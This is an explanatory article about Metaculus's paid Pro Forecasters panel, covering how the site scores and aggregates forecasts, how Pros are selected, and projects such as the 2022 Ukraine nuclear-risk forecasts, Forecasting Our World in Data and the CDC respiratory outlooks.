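# Metaculus Pro Forecasters: how a paid forecasting panel began, how it is chosen and how it works

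## How Metaculus collects and scores forecasts

Metaculus is an American website where anyone can publish probabilities for future events and receive an accuracy score once the outcome is known. The company that runs it also pays a small panel, the Pro Forecasters, to answer clients' questions and explain their reasoning. The panel grew out of the open site, where Metaculus recruits most of the panel's members.

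According to Metaculus's own history, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started the site, which opened in 2015. Aguirre had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the safety of AI and other disruptive technologies. In September 2022 Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that writes public aims into its charter. Metaculus (2022) attributed the change to the nature of its work with forecasters, nonprofits, foundations, public agencies and academic researchers. By 2025 users had submitted more than ten thousand questions, over half of which had an outcome, according to *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), a study of exchange-rate forecasts on the site.

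Metaculus asks each user for a probability and combines the answers. People often mistake it for a prediction market, where traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, with real or play money, and the price serves as the forecast. Metaculus users stake nothing, but they can earn a score, a place in the rankings and, in some tournaments, cash. Metaculus's (2026) page for its autumn cup lists a prize pool of $5,000.

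### From question to outcome

Metaculus staff write many of the questions, but any logged-in user can propose one. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit them so that readers would agree, both before and after the event, on what counts as a yes. For example, "When will the United States collapse?" is too vague, but a question about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050 is acceptable because anyone can look up the number. Some questions ask for a number, a date or one of several options. The formulas below use the simplest kind, which has only two answers, yes and no.

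Each question has three dates. Forecasting begins on the open date, and from then on Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the wording because people have already made forecasts. Nobody can change a forecast after the close date. The resolution date is when the company expects the outcome to be clear, though this is often a guess. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, which means recording its official outcome.

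Some questions never get a usable outcome, and nobody receives a score for them. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain uncertain. For example, one question asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some troops clearly did, probably more than 100, but no source confirmed the number. Administrators annul a question when the facts are clear but the question's wording does not fit them.

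To forecast on a yes/no question, a user drags a slider or types a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. The forecast stands until the user changes or withdraws it, or until it expires. By default, it expires after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the user confirms it, which keeps abandoned forecasts from accumulating.

### The Community Prediction

From the standing forecasts Metaculus calculates the Community Prediction, its public aggregate of what users currently think. It keeps only the latest forecast from each user and numbers these from oldest to newest, so that the oldest has n = 1. Each forecast then gets a weight w that grows with its number:

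w(n) ∝ e^√n

On a yes/no question, the aggregate, called the Community Prediction, is the weighted median of the forecasts. With the forecasts ordered from the lowest probability to the highest, this is the forecast at which the running total of the weights reaches half of the total weight.

The square root makes the weights grow much more slowly than the exponential alone would. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast weighs about 19 times as much as the fiftieth, and the newest twelve together carry about half the weight. A dozen people responding to fresh news can therefore shift the figure a long way. One person who enters 1% as a joke can hardly move it, because a median doesn't depend on how far out an outlier lies.

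By default, Metaculus leaves bots, AI systems that submit forecasts without a human choosing the numbers, out of the Community Prediction. It also hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few answers do not anchor later ones. In tournaments, hiding it also keeps users from earning decent scores by copying it, since the aggregate is on average much better than most forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. The usual explanation for this accuracy is that people have different information and make different mistakes, many of which cancel out unless the whole crowd errs in the same direction.

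Until November 2024, Metaculus had a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with better track records. This should improve accuracy if forecasting skill differs between people and lasts. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction. (The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, averaged over questions. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.) A gap of 0.001 would make no practical difference to anyone relying on the forecasts. This result doesn't show that selecting good forecasters is pointless, because the model could only reweight people who had already chosen to answer. It could not get the best forecasters to take up a question or come back to it a week later.

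### Baseline and peer scores

In November 2023, Metaculus replaced its points system with two scores for individual forecasters. Both are based on the log score, ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

The logarithm rewards honest forecasts. Suppose a site used p as the score and asked whether a fair die would land on six. A forecaster who answered truthfully, 17%, would average 0.72, while one who said 5% would average 0.80, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Under the log score, forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting what they believe, which makes it a "proper" scoring rule. The log score also penalizes false certainty heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster almost nothing if they are right and loses them many points if they are wrong. This suits Metaculus, which counts rare outcomes with large effects among its forecasting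 priorities.

The baseline score compares a forecast with a fixed, uninformed one. For a yes/no question the uninformed forecast is 50%, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula as

baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and complete certainty in the right answer would score 100. Wrong forecasts can lose much more than right ones can gain. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance to an event that then happens scores −897.

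The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. With N other forecasters, whose probabilities for the actual outcome were p₁ to p_N, it is the average difference in log scores, times 100:

peer score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ (ln p − ln pᵢ)

The peer scores on a question always add up to zero, because every point one forecaster gains over another is a point the other loses.

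Suppose a question has two forecasters. Alex says 80% and Cedar says 20% from the opening to the close, and the event happens. Alex's peer score is 100 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about +139, and Cedar's is −139. Their baseline scores are +68 and −132. If the event had not happened, Alex and Cedar would have swapped both scores.

The full Metaculus example from which these two characters come lasts five days and has a third forecaster, Bailey, who says 60% for three days and then withdraws. Cedar arrives on the second day. Alex stays at 80% throughout, earning 6 points on the first day against Bailey alone, 17 on each of the next two days against both rivals, and 28 on each of the last two against Cedar alone, for a total of +96. Alex's daily points changed only because the competition did. A peer score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the peers were, and a modest score in a field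 of experts may reflect more skill than a high one among beginners.

The example uses daily sums because Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question was due to stay open, counting the time before a user's first forecast as zero. This favours people who forecast early and update diligently, so the score partly measures attention rather than judgement. A spot score removes that effect by applying the same formula only to the forecast standing at one set moment, normally when the Community Prediction first becomes visible. A spot peer score therefore compares everyone's forecasts at the same moment.

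Metaculus ranks users by the average of their peer scores and, in a separate ranking, by the total of their baseline scores, as it explained when it introduced them. Averaging allows people who research a few questions deeply to rank well, while totalling favours people who forecast on many questions.

### Telling skill from luck

A score on a single question says almost nothing about the forecaster. Suppose an event really has an 80% chance of happening. The baseline scores for four possible forecasts, from Metaculus, are:

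| Forecast | Average to expect | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −34 | +99 | −564 |
| 90% | +21 | +85 | −232 |
| 80% | +28 | +68 | −132 |
| 70% | +24 | +48 | −74 |

If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% can expect the best score. But the event will happen four times out of five, and when it does, an overconfident forecaster who said 90% scores better, and one who said 99% scores better still.

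More questions help, but slowly. If the forecasters at 80% and 90% answer ten such questions, each independent of the others, the overconfident one still has about a 38% chance of being ahead. Their expected scores differ by only about 6 points per question, while chance typically moves the difference on a single question by around 47 points. It takes roughly 200 questions for the expected average difference to be twice as large as its typical chance variation. More extreme overconfidence shows up sooner. After ten questions, a forecaster at 99% is ahead of the one at 80% only if all ten events happened, which has about an 11% chance.

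With real questions, nobody knows the true probabilities, and questions often have related outcomes. Ten questions about the same election are closer to one test than to ten, and Metaculus typically gives such overlapping questions less weight in its tournaments. Some questions are also easier than others. A user who forecasts only near-certain outcomes can earn a high baseline score without much skill, which is one reason to look at the peer score as well, since it compares the user with others on the same easy questions. Even so, a ranking based on a few dozen resolved questions (those with a known and recorded outcome) will include some people who were mainly lucky.

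### What a client cannot count on

With enough users and time, this system produces good probabilities cheaply. An organisation that wants an answer to a particular question has other needs, which the open site may not meet.

A client cannot be sure who will answer its question. Users pick the questions that interest them, so a technical question, such as one about grain storage, may attract only a few forecasters, none of whom knows the subject. Prize money can draw more people, but the client still cannot choose them.

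It is hard to predict when a proposed question will be published, because moderators receive more proposals than they can publish at once and Metaculus gives lower priority to topics outside its main areas, which include science, technology, health and geopolitics. Once the question is open, users forecast when they happen to visit, and their forecasts may become outdated before they return.

The explanation is the least certain of the three. Users only have to supply a number. Many also write comments, some of them excellent, but the Community Prediction is a median of the numbers and includes no reasoning. A client who sees it fall from 40% to 25% may or may not find the reason in the comments. Metaculus acknowledged this problem in November 2021, when it introduced essays built around forecasts because a number alone may not give decision-makers the information they need.

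Before AI forecasters became good enough to compete, people who wanted a forecast had two options, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They could look up Metaculus or a prediction market, which covered only a small sample of questions of general interest, or they could hire a team of superforecasters, which cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. Superforecasters are people recognised for top accuracy in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project or by its successor company.

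## The first paid panel, 2022 to 2023

Metaculus put together its own team in March 2022, within days of Russia invading Ukraine on 24 February. Policymakers and the public wanted to know whether the war could turn nuclear, so the company recruited 13 experienced users to answer eight questions about it in a confidential project. The questions opened on 5 March. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), Metaculus' account of the project, introduces the group with the words "we will call them Metaculus Pro Forecasters in this report", which suggests that the name was new.

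In her review of 2022, Gaia Dempsey, then the chief executive, also described the programme as a response to the sharp rise in global uncertainty when the war broke out. Metaculus designed new procedures for the panel, including a review for infohazards (information that could do harm if it spread), and recruited more than 30 candidates during the year. Dempsey gave no launch date, so 5 March 2022 is the earliest firm date for the panel's work. Neither account states when payment began.

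Foretell, a forecasting site started by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, introduced a paid programme called Pro Forecasters in April 2021, before Metaculus had one. *Foretell’s Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* (Pineda, 2021) describes a group of 50 people who received training and a monthly payment for at least ten hours of forecasting a month. Most had done well in Foretell's first season, but Foretell kept a few places for people who ranked highly on other sites, such as Metaculus.

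The programme continued when Foretell became INFER and later the RAND Forecasting Initiative. INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022), published a month before the Metaculus nuclear project began, invited 10 to 15 more people with a record on sites like Metaculus to join. For 2023, INFER planned a group of up to 100, according to its *2023 Pros Selections*. The same person could therefore be a Pro Forecaster on both sites, but the shared name doesn't show that Metaculus took the idea from INFER.

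### The nuclear forecasts

The 13 forecasters worked in a private space on the Metaculus site. The company encouraged them to explain their forecasts in comments and to revise them as news came in. They also met twice on Zoom to discuss their reasoning. On 24 March, their median probability of a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia before 2023 was 0.35%.

The forecasters considered an accident or false alarm a more likely cause of war than deliberate escalation. One forecaster broke the deliberate route into four steps, each depending on the one before: a clash with more than 100 NATO casualties, a NATO member's call for collective defence, a Russian nuclear strike on NATO territory, and full-scale war. The group agreed that the probability of all four steps happening was well below 0.25%. For the accidental route, they counted two dangerous false alarms in 50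 years, in 1983 and 1995, which is a rate of 4% a year. Most such incidents would not end in war.

The forecasters explained some forecasts better than others. They gave no substantial reasons for their forecasts on whether a Russian weapon would explode in a NATO country other than the United States, and Metaculus presumed that their reasons resembled those given elsewhere. The software also did not allow forecasts below 1% on any question but the first, although many of the forecasters believed that the true probability was lower.

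No nuclear weapon exploded in 2022, but that is very weak evidence about the quality of the main forecast. The Pros gave a full-scale exchange a probability of 0.35%, which earns a baseline score of about 99. A forecast ten times as high, 3.5%, would have earned about 95. Policymakers may want forecasts of rare disasters more than any others from a panel, but these are also the hardest to check.

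The question about Belarus was a slightly better test. Metaculus (2022) reported a median of 35% for Russia placing nuclear weapons there before 2023, although its summary has 30%. One reader offered to bet against the forecasters at the odds implied by the lower number. The reader would have won, since Russia did not announce the deployment until March 2023. But a single "no" to a 35% forecast is unremarkable. The event came soon after the deadline, which suggests that the Pros were right to take it seriously.

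### Who qualified

Metaculus chose people who met "most if not all" of five criteria: a score in the top 2% of all Metaculus forecasters, forecasts on at least 75 resolved questions, at least a year of experience, forecasts in several subject areas, and a history of explaining their forecasts in comments. Its February 2023 report on a later project listed the same five criteria without the qualifier "most if not all".

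The first criterion is narrow. Metaculus put its full community at more than 2,000 forecasters in the 2023 report, and 2% of 2,000 is 40. The last criterion is about writing comments rather than accuracy. A client who wanted reasons would have had little use for a brilliant forecaster who never wrote a comment.

These criteria reduce the role of luck without removing it. In the earlier example, two forecasters say 80% and 90% about events that really have an 80% chance. After 75 independent questions, the overconfident one still has about a 9% chance of being ahead. Most of the Pros had years of experience and had answered hundreds of questions, which helps. But in the Federation of American Scientists' *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*, Schoenegger, a behavioural economist and one of the first Pros, said he had been forecasting for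 about 18 months. He thought nobody yet knew whether that record would predict better-than-average results over the next 40 years.

Figures for the panel's size differ because they count different groups. The nuclear project had 13 members, and Dempsey's "over 30" refers to candidates recruited in 2022. Nearly 20 Pros took part in the first large project that autumn. In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists put the whole panel at about two dozen.

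### Forecasting Our World in Data

That first large project was called Forecasting Our World in Data, after the website Our World in Data, which charts long-run statistics on global problems. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for it. The first questions opened on 12 October 2022, and FTX went bankrupt a month later. When a reader asked what would happen to the prizes if Metaculus had to return the grant, Metaculus promised to pay the winners anyway.

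The project covered 30 measures, including carbon dioxide emissions, the number of chickens slaughtered for meat and the computation used to train AI systems. Forecasters predicted each measure for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. The public could forecast all 30. The Pros forecast 20 of them in a private space, with at least ten Pros on every question. Metaculus chose ten of the 20 from the top of its own ranking, and Good Judgment, which also had a grant from the fund, chose the other ten. The two organisations also agreed to ask the Pros and Good Judgment's Superforecasters the same ten questions on their separate platforms. Metaculus (2022) announced this as their first collaboration, intended to compare results and methods.

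Metaculus offered $20,000 in prizes in the public tournament. Under the rules in Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, $8,000 was for accuracy on the 2023 questions and another $8,000 was for accuracy on the 2025 questions. The remaining $4,000 was for the best comments on the three later dates, because accuracy prizes for those would have taken up to a century to award. Metaculus hid the public median for the first month on the 2023 questions and for the first three months on the rest.

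The prizes attracted fewer people than some expected. On a side question, Metaculus' *The Forecasting Our World In Data Tournament has launched!*, a handful of users predicted how many people would forecast on at least half the questions. Their median prediction was about 43, but only 21 people did. A typical question drew 19 public forecasters, so the project compared a panel of at least 10 selected people with a fairly small group of volunteers, not a large crowd.

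Questions on every measure except world population and economic growth per person would resolve as Ambiguous if humanity went extinct or lost its developed society. The forecasts for 2122 therefore mostly describe a world that has avoided both. The population forecast indicates how much this leaves out, since the Pros gave a 16% chance that fewer than 500 million people would be alive in 2122.

### Where the Pros and the public differed

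Metaculus reported notable differences between the two groups, and within each of them, but it published the report on 1 February 2023, before anyone could know which group was right. Some of the forecasts for 2025 are now open to a rough check:

| Measure for 2025 | Pros' median | Public forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects launched into space | 4,300 | 4,000 | 4,510 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions, billion tonnes | 38.1 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
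| Nuclear warheads in stockpiles | 9,520 | 9,380 | 9,614 |
| Fastest supercomputer, billion billion operations per second | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| People living in liberal democracies, billions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Largest AI training run, in units of 10²⁵ operations | 2.9 | 6.6 | about 50 |

The Pros were closer on five of these six measures. The clearest difference was on emissions, which the public expected to fall slightly between 2023 and 2025 and the Pros expected to rise slightly. The public came closer on AI training, where the actual figure was nearly 8 times the public's median and about 17 times the Pros'.

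This falls well short of a proper score. Forecasters entered whole probability distributions, and a median doesn't show how confident they were. Only six of the 20 measures are included, and they were not chosen at random. The later figure for space launches comes from Our World in Data, whose data is used to resolve the questions, but the emissions figure is a projection by the Global Carbon Project and the rest come from other organizations.

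The public column uses Metaculus's old performance-weighted aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, while the Pro column uses a plain median. The Pros' forecasts were also not independent of the public's. The Pros often cited public forecasts on related Metaculus questions, and they took the community's prediction into account when forecasting the population in 2122.

Metaculus expected four of the measures to resolve too late for the prizes: American productivity, the number of people living on less than $10 a day, deaths from terrorism, and trust in government. Its cut-off for the 2025 questions is 1 May 2027. Nobody can score the forecasts for 2032, 2052 and 2122 yet, although those long horizons were much of the reason for the project.

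The written reasoning is useful even when the forecasts were wrong. One Pro explained how he predicted the speed of the fastest supercomputer. He took the 2022 record of 1.1 billion billion operations per second and assumed it would grow by 53% a year, the average since 2011. That gave 3.9 billion billion after three years, close to the panel's median of 4.1. The record actually grew by about 18% a year. A client who reads his comment can see which assumption was wrong, and could have questioned it in 2022.

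In their comments on liberal democracies, the Pros considered the possibility that the 2024 elections would cause turmoil in the United States and end its status as a liberal democracy. The V-Dem Institute, which classifies countries' political systems, has since removed the United States from that category, and this accounts for much of the drop to 0.6 billion people. A median hardly moves in response to a possibility that most forecasters consider unlikely, however large its effect would be, so a client who looked only at the median would have missed the warning in the comments.

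### Other early projects

In 2022 Metaculus also worked with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, on nuclear relations between the United States and China. The project looked for points where governments could intervene to reduce nuclear danger, especially as AI enters the systems that command and control nuclear weapons. Dempsey wrote that the report combined the views of nuclear and policy experts with those of the Pros. In the Ukraine project, by contrast, the Pros' own forecasts were the main product.

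The Climate Tipping Points Tournament followed in 2023, in partnership with the Federation of American Scientists. The aim was to show policymakers how forecasting could help them. Some questions were about the supply of materials such as lithium for electric vehicles, and Schoenegger prepared for them by reading reports on each resource.

### How a Pro forecast differs from the Community Prediction

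In the early projects, the Pro forecast was a plain median, while the Community Prediction gave extra weight to recent forecasts. The two differ more in how forecasters make their individual forecasts than in how those forecasts are combined.

Metaculus chooses the forecasters for each Pro project, so it can promise a client a minimum number of them on every question, even if the subject is dull.

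The incentives differ too. In a public tournament, a forecaster who shares a good argument helps rivals win the prize money. Schoenegger described this as a constant tension between collaborating and winning. He said that on Pro projects Metaculus rewarded forecasters partly for sharing information and writing out their reasons, and that he enjoyed reading how others approached the same question. Metaculus staff could then summarise the comments for the client.

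The behaviour Metaculus observed most often in the Our World in Data project, especially among the Pros, was citing a colleague's comment and adjusting a forecast in response. Sometimes the group converged. This helps if the comment is right, but it can also spread one person's mistake, and a median of ten forecasts is less useful when the ten people have talked each other into the same view. For the climate tournament, Schoenegger entered all his numbers on the first day so that other forecasters would not sway him.

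Finally, Pros can work in private, whereas the Community Prediction becomes public once the hidden period ends. The nuclear project was confidential while the forecasters worked on it, but Metaculus later published the results. Working in private allows Pros to forecast on questions that a client does not want to reveal or that could be dangerous to discuss openly. However, outsiders can check these forecasts only if Metaculus or the client releases them.

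### Whether a few good forecasters beat the crowd

These advantages don't guarantee that a small group is more accurate. A Metaculus employee tested whether it is, using the site's yes/no questions. For each question, the analyst ranked users by their performance relative to others, using only results from before the question opened, then took the best 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 who had forecast on it and combined their forecasts in the same way as the Community Prediction. The analyst compared Brier scores on 1,033 questions, each with at least 50 forecasters.

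Groups of top forecasters almost always did worse than the full Community Prediction, which included them, and did not clearly beat it at any group size. Against the rest of the crowd, the top five always lost. Groups of 10 to 20 sometimes won, and groups of 20 or more won reliably, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. On questions with more forecasters, the rest of the crowd was better on average. Even removing the worst forecasters made the Community Prediction slightly less accurate, perhaps because a low rank often meant only that a user was new.

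This result suggests that the best individual forecasters do not necessarily make the best group, though timing may explain some of it. The analyst scored forecasts over a question's whole life, so a few good users who forecast once and never return will fall behind a crowd in which somebody is always reacting to the news. Paid forecasters whose job includes updating might not have this problem.

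The analyst also warned that the ranking used only past performance, while Metaculus selected its Pros on experience, range and written explanations as well. The users in the analysis were forecasting casually and individually. Members of a panel can discuss the question, and they might work harder because they have pay, a title and personal responsibility for the answers. The analysis could not measure the effects of these differences.

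It also left out the questions for which a client is most likely to need a panel. Every question in the analysis had at least 50 forecasters, while those in the Our World in Data tournament had an average of 19. The selected groups did relatively better as the crowd became smaller, so they probably have the best chance of an advantage on questions that attract few forecasters. If a question has several hundred active forecasters, a client who only wants an accurate number may do just as well with the crowd's free forecast.

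## How Pros are selected, assigned and paid

Metaculus recruited its first Pros under a points system that was hard to interpret. The points roughly combined today's baseline and peer scores, with extra weight depending on how many people had forecast on a question. An unusually accurate forecaster could have the same total as someone who had simply made many forecasts. In November 2023 Metaculus separated the scores and built new leaderboards on them, partly, it said, to "more rigorously identify top forecasting talent".

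### The leaderboards

Metaculus uses three of these leaderboards to choose Pros: Peer Accuracy, Baseline Accuracy and Comments.

Metaculus took several attempts to design Peer Accuracy. It first ranked users by their plain average peer score, but the top places went to people who had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. Requiring at least 30 questions didn't solve the problem, because the new leaders had answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus then dropped the minimum and gave anyone with fewer than 40 questions enough imaginary ones, each with a score of 0, to reach 40.

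The current formula, from Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, is slightly different. It uses coverage, which is the share of a question's lifetime during which the user had a forecast standing:

peer accuracy = total peer score / total coverage

If the total coverage is below 30, Metaculus treats it as 30. Someone who earns +139 on a single question and answers nothing else therefore gets 139/30, or about 4.6.

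Dividing by coverage also removes the penalty for joining a question late. Suppose a forecaster averages +20 on 40 questions, joins another one halfway through and does just as well from then on. The late question earns only +10, because the first half counts as zero. A plain average would fall to 19.8, but 810 points divided by a coverage of 40.5 is still 20.

Baseline Accuracy is a total, while the Comments leaderboard uses an h-index, borrowed from academic publishing, because Metaculus wanted to reward both quality and quantity. A user has an h-index of 10 if ten of their comments each have at least ten upvotes. One comment with 100 upvotes gives an index of 1, and fifty comments with two upvotes each give an index of 2. Upvotes reflect what other users liked, which may not be what a client needs.

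### The current criteria

Metaculus now selects Pros from the forecasters with the highest weighted averages across the three leaderboards and several time periods. Peer Accuracy has the largest weight, but forecasters must score well in all three categories. They also need at least 75 resolved questions, forecasts in several subject areas and a year of experience, much as in 2022.

Metaculus also looks for people with a history of clear, insightful comments who will disagree with their peers politely. In the Our World in Data project, Pros often changed their forecasts after reading a colleague's comment, so a panel needs members who will object when a comment is wrong.

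An invented example shows how the weighted average could work. Suppose Metaculus converted each leaderboard result to a scale from 0 to 100, and two candidates had these results:

| | Peer | Baseline | Comments | Average with weights 50/25/25 | Average with weights 65/25/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 98 | 90 | 20 | 76.5 | 88.2 |
| Ben | 88 | 85 | 85 | 86.5 | 87.0 |

Ana scores better than Ben on both accuracy measures, but she rarely comments. Ben ranks well ahead of her under the first set of weights and narrowly behind her under the second. Since Metaculus wants good scores in every category, its real weights should favour someone like Ben.

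Metaculus does not publish those weights, the cut-off, the periods it includes or how it puts the leaderboards on a common scale, so outsiders cannot work out who should qualify. The scaling matters because a baseline total can run into thousands while a comments score may be a single digit.

Metaculus also has no published rule for removing a Pro whose results decline. The public leaderboards would be an awkward basis for such a rule, because Metaculus awards medals only for public activity. A Pro who spent most of a year on confidential projects could fall in the rankings without becoming less accurate.

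### Forecasters from elsewhere

Metaculus also considers people who have shown excellent forecasting ability on other platforms. It doesn't say what credentials would qualify them or whether the 75-question minimum applies to them.

No public account seems to identify a Pro who joined because they were a Superforecaster, though that would be a plausible route. The closest case is Scott Eastman. The Org's directory entry *Scott Eastman* lists him as a Good Judgment Superforecaster, a Metaculus Pro and a Pro for the RAND Forecasting Initiative, but doesn't show which role came first or whether one led to another.

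### How much a good record proves

When the Federation of American Scientists interviewed Philipp Schoenegger in 2023, he had made about 6,000 forecasts on Metaculus but doubted that his 18 months of good results proved lasting skill. Metaculus, by contrast, describes prediction as a talent that persists over time.

Requiring at least 75 questions only partly resolves his doubt. Suppose 2,000 equally skilled forecasters each answer 75 independent questions, and chance typically moves a score by 50 points per question. The luckiest 40, or top 2%, would still average at least 12 points above the rest. Quadrupling the number of questions to 300 would only halve that lead, to about 6 points.

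Using several time periods helps more. If these 2,000 equally skilled people were ranked separately in two years, each would have a 0.04% chance of reaching the top 2% both times, so on average fewer than one would do it. But a newcomer can qualify after a year, when there may be little other data to compare.

Short records can also mislead because some questions resolve early only if something happens. Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving Yes in the first week and otherwise resolving No at the end. An optimist forecasts 99% on all ten. After a week, five have resolved, all of them Yes, and the optimist looks highly skilled, with an average baseline score of +99 if each forecast is scored once. After five years, the other five have resolved No, and the average is about −230.

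Metaculus deals with this on its leaderboards by keeping each question in its originally assigned period, even if it closes early. As published, the 75-question minimum has no such safeguard, since it counts resolved questions of any length. Eighteen months of results are also weak evidence of how well someone can forecast events in 2050, which some clients ask about.

### From first contact to delivery

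A commission begins when an organisation contacts Metaculus. Metaculus helps the client choose questions, either by breaking a broad uncertainty into new questions or by finding existing ones on its site. Metaculus has advertised for a head of consulting services who would be responsible for the client from the first discussion of scope to final delivery, working with a Forecasting Program Coordinator.

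Metaculus then selects a team and agrees a timetable. It has not published a rule for matching Pros to projects, but its short biographies of them emphasise their subject areas. For example, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, focuses on AI, nuclear risks, Ukraine and supply chains in his professional forecasting.

The choice of team can affect the answer. A Pro who posts as exmateriae, a lawyer by trade, said that the Pros Metaculus has picked for AI questions are much more "bullish" than the superforecasters exmateriae has seen. Some of these Pros worked in AI. exmateriae acknowledged that this was not a direct comparison, and added that their own mistakes about AI came more often from expecting progress too soon than too late. People who know a field well may notice more but may also share its assumptions. A client who sees only the median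 cannot tell how a different team would have answered.

Metaculus tells prospective partners that they can have the Pros forecast on public Metaculus questions or on a private instance, a separate copy of the platform for the partner's own organisation. The Pros give reasons for their forecasts in both cases.

Schoenegger begins with a simple model, which never accounts for more than half of his final forecast. The rest comes from background reading. To predict the end of Queen Elizabeth II's reign, for example, he would start with how often British monarchs abdicate and how long people live. At her age, the chance of death might be 20% a year, or 49% over three years. He would then adjust the figure for her good health and for any credible argument he had read.

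The Pros' work may be delivered as a single report. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, commissioned forecasts of the budgets of two American research agencies, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, for fiscal years 2026 to 2028. In the eight-page report, Metaculus' *Research Agencies Outlook* (2025), the Pros expected both agencies to avoid the deep cuts the Trump administration had proposed. They thought the National Science Foundation was at greater risk in 2026, because the House and Senate proposals for it were $2 billion apart, but they expected its final budget to be closer to the Senate's higher figure.

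### Forecasting for the CDC

The respiratory disease project for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is an example of work for a client that needs regular updates. The National Science Foundation has supported the project since its first season. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2023/24* (2023) opened in December 2023 with eight Pros, who shared their forecasts and reasons with the public. The questions covered influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, a virus that is most dangerous to infants and older people. Some were about hospitalisation rates at two-week intervals, and others were about the height and timing of each peak.

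Eight Pros also took part in the second season, which began in July 2024. CDC staff helped design it, and the Pros regularly gave the agency forecasts and analysis. According to Metaculus (2025), CDC included aggregate probability estimates in its seasonal outlook for the first time that year. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook* gave a roughly 80% chance that the combined peak would be similar to or lower than the previous season's. CDC had consulted a range of its own and outside experts, so the figure can't be credited to the Pros alone.

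For the 2025/26 season the team had five Pros. Some forecasts changed a great deal between Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update October 2025* (2025) and Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update March 2026* (2026). The ranges in brackets are those within which forecasters gave the result a 50% chance of falling:

| Question | 24 October 2025 | 16 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US measles cases in 2026 | 721 (306 to 1,572) | 5,326 (3,925 to 6,884) |
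| Peak RSV hospitalisations per 100,000 people | 3.5 (2.9 to 4.0) | 3.48 (3.15 to 3.91) |
| Date of the RSV peak | 5 January (27 December to 18 January) | 1 March (22 February to 10 March) |

The October forecast for RSV was almost exactly right about the height of the peak but nearly two months off on its date. The forecasters had good reason to expect an earlier peak, since RSV had not peaked after mid-January in any of the previous ten years.

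The measles forecast was much further off. In October, forecasters reasoned that cases had usually fallen sharply after a year with many, although they noted that falling vaccination rates were making large outbreaks more common. By late February the country had 1,136 confirmed cases, already well above the median forecast for the whole year, and Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update February 2026* (2026) raised the estimate to more than 5,000. A client who had planned around the October number would have been badly prepared, though the monthly reports showed by February that it was out of date.

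The October report also contains an error. It gives an 8% chance of more than 2,000 measles cases and, a few lines later, an 8% chance of more than 5,000. Both forecasts could be right only if the forecasters thought a total between 2,000 and 5,000 was practically impossible.

In Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update November 2025* (2025), forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of flu vaccination because early sales and insurance data suggested weak demand. They raised those estimates significantly in the *Respiratory Outlook Update January 2026* (2026), after the December figures did not show the expected drop.

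Forecasters sometimes pointed out problems with the data in their written reasons. In March, hospitals had admitted 5% of reported measles patients, compared with 11% the year before. One forecaster noted that South Carolina did not require hospitals to report measles admissions, so part of the drop might not be real. The group expected the rate to rise to 9%.

The questions were public, and these numbers normally combined the Pros' forecasts with those of other users. In March, Metaculus switched to the Pros' forecasts alone for measles and for the size of the COVID-19 peak because of what it called erroneous community forecasts, but it did not explain the errors. The measles figures in the table may therefore come from different groups, and the later one comes from at most five people. In the Metaculus employee's analysis, *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, groups of five always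 did worse than the rest of the crowd. But that crowd presumably made few erroneous entries, so using the Pros alone may still have been better here.

### Pay and prizes

Metaculus does not publish how much it pays Pros, whether it pays by the hour, question or project, or whether accuracy affects the amount. The project pages list the National Science Foundation grants but not a forecaster's fee, and neither Schoenegger nor exmateriae mentions one in their published remarks. The price of hiring a team of superforecasters doesn't show what Pros earn, because clients pay it to another company.

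Unlike pay for an assigned project, tournament prizes come from a pool that Metaculus divides according to performance. People who forecast more, and more accurately, receive a larger share, but a forecaster can spend weeks on a tournament and win nothing. In early 2025, more than 17,000 people registered for a contest that Metaculus ran with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. The prizes totaled $25,000, or less than $1.50 per registrant.

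Federal rules prohibited prizes in the respiratory project, so Metaculus could offer public forecasters only recognition. It could still engage Pros to follow the questions all season.

Some rewards are indirect. exmateriae, a lawyer, said that being one of the best Metaculus forecasters had made it possible to work with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

### How many Pros there are

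Metaculus does not say how many Pros are currently on the panel. The most recent public estimate of the whole pool, from the Federation of American Scientists in 2023, was "about two dozen", and people may have joined or left since.

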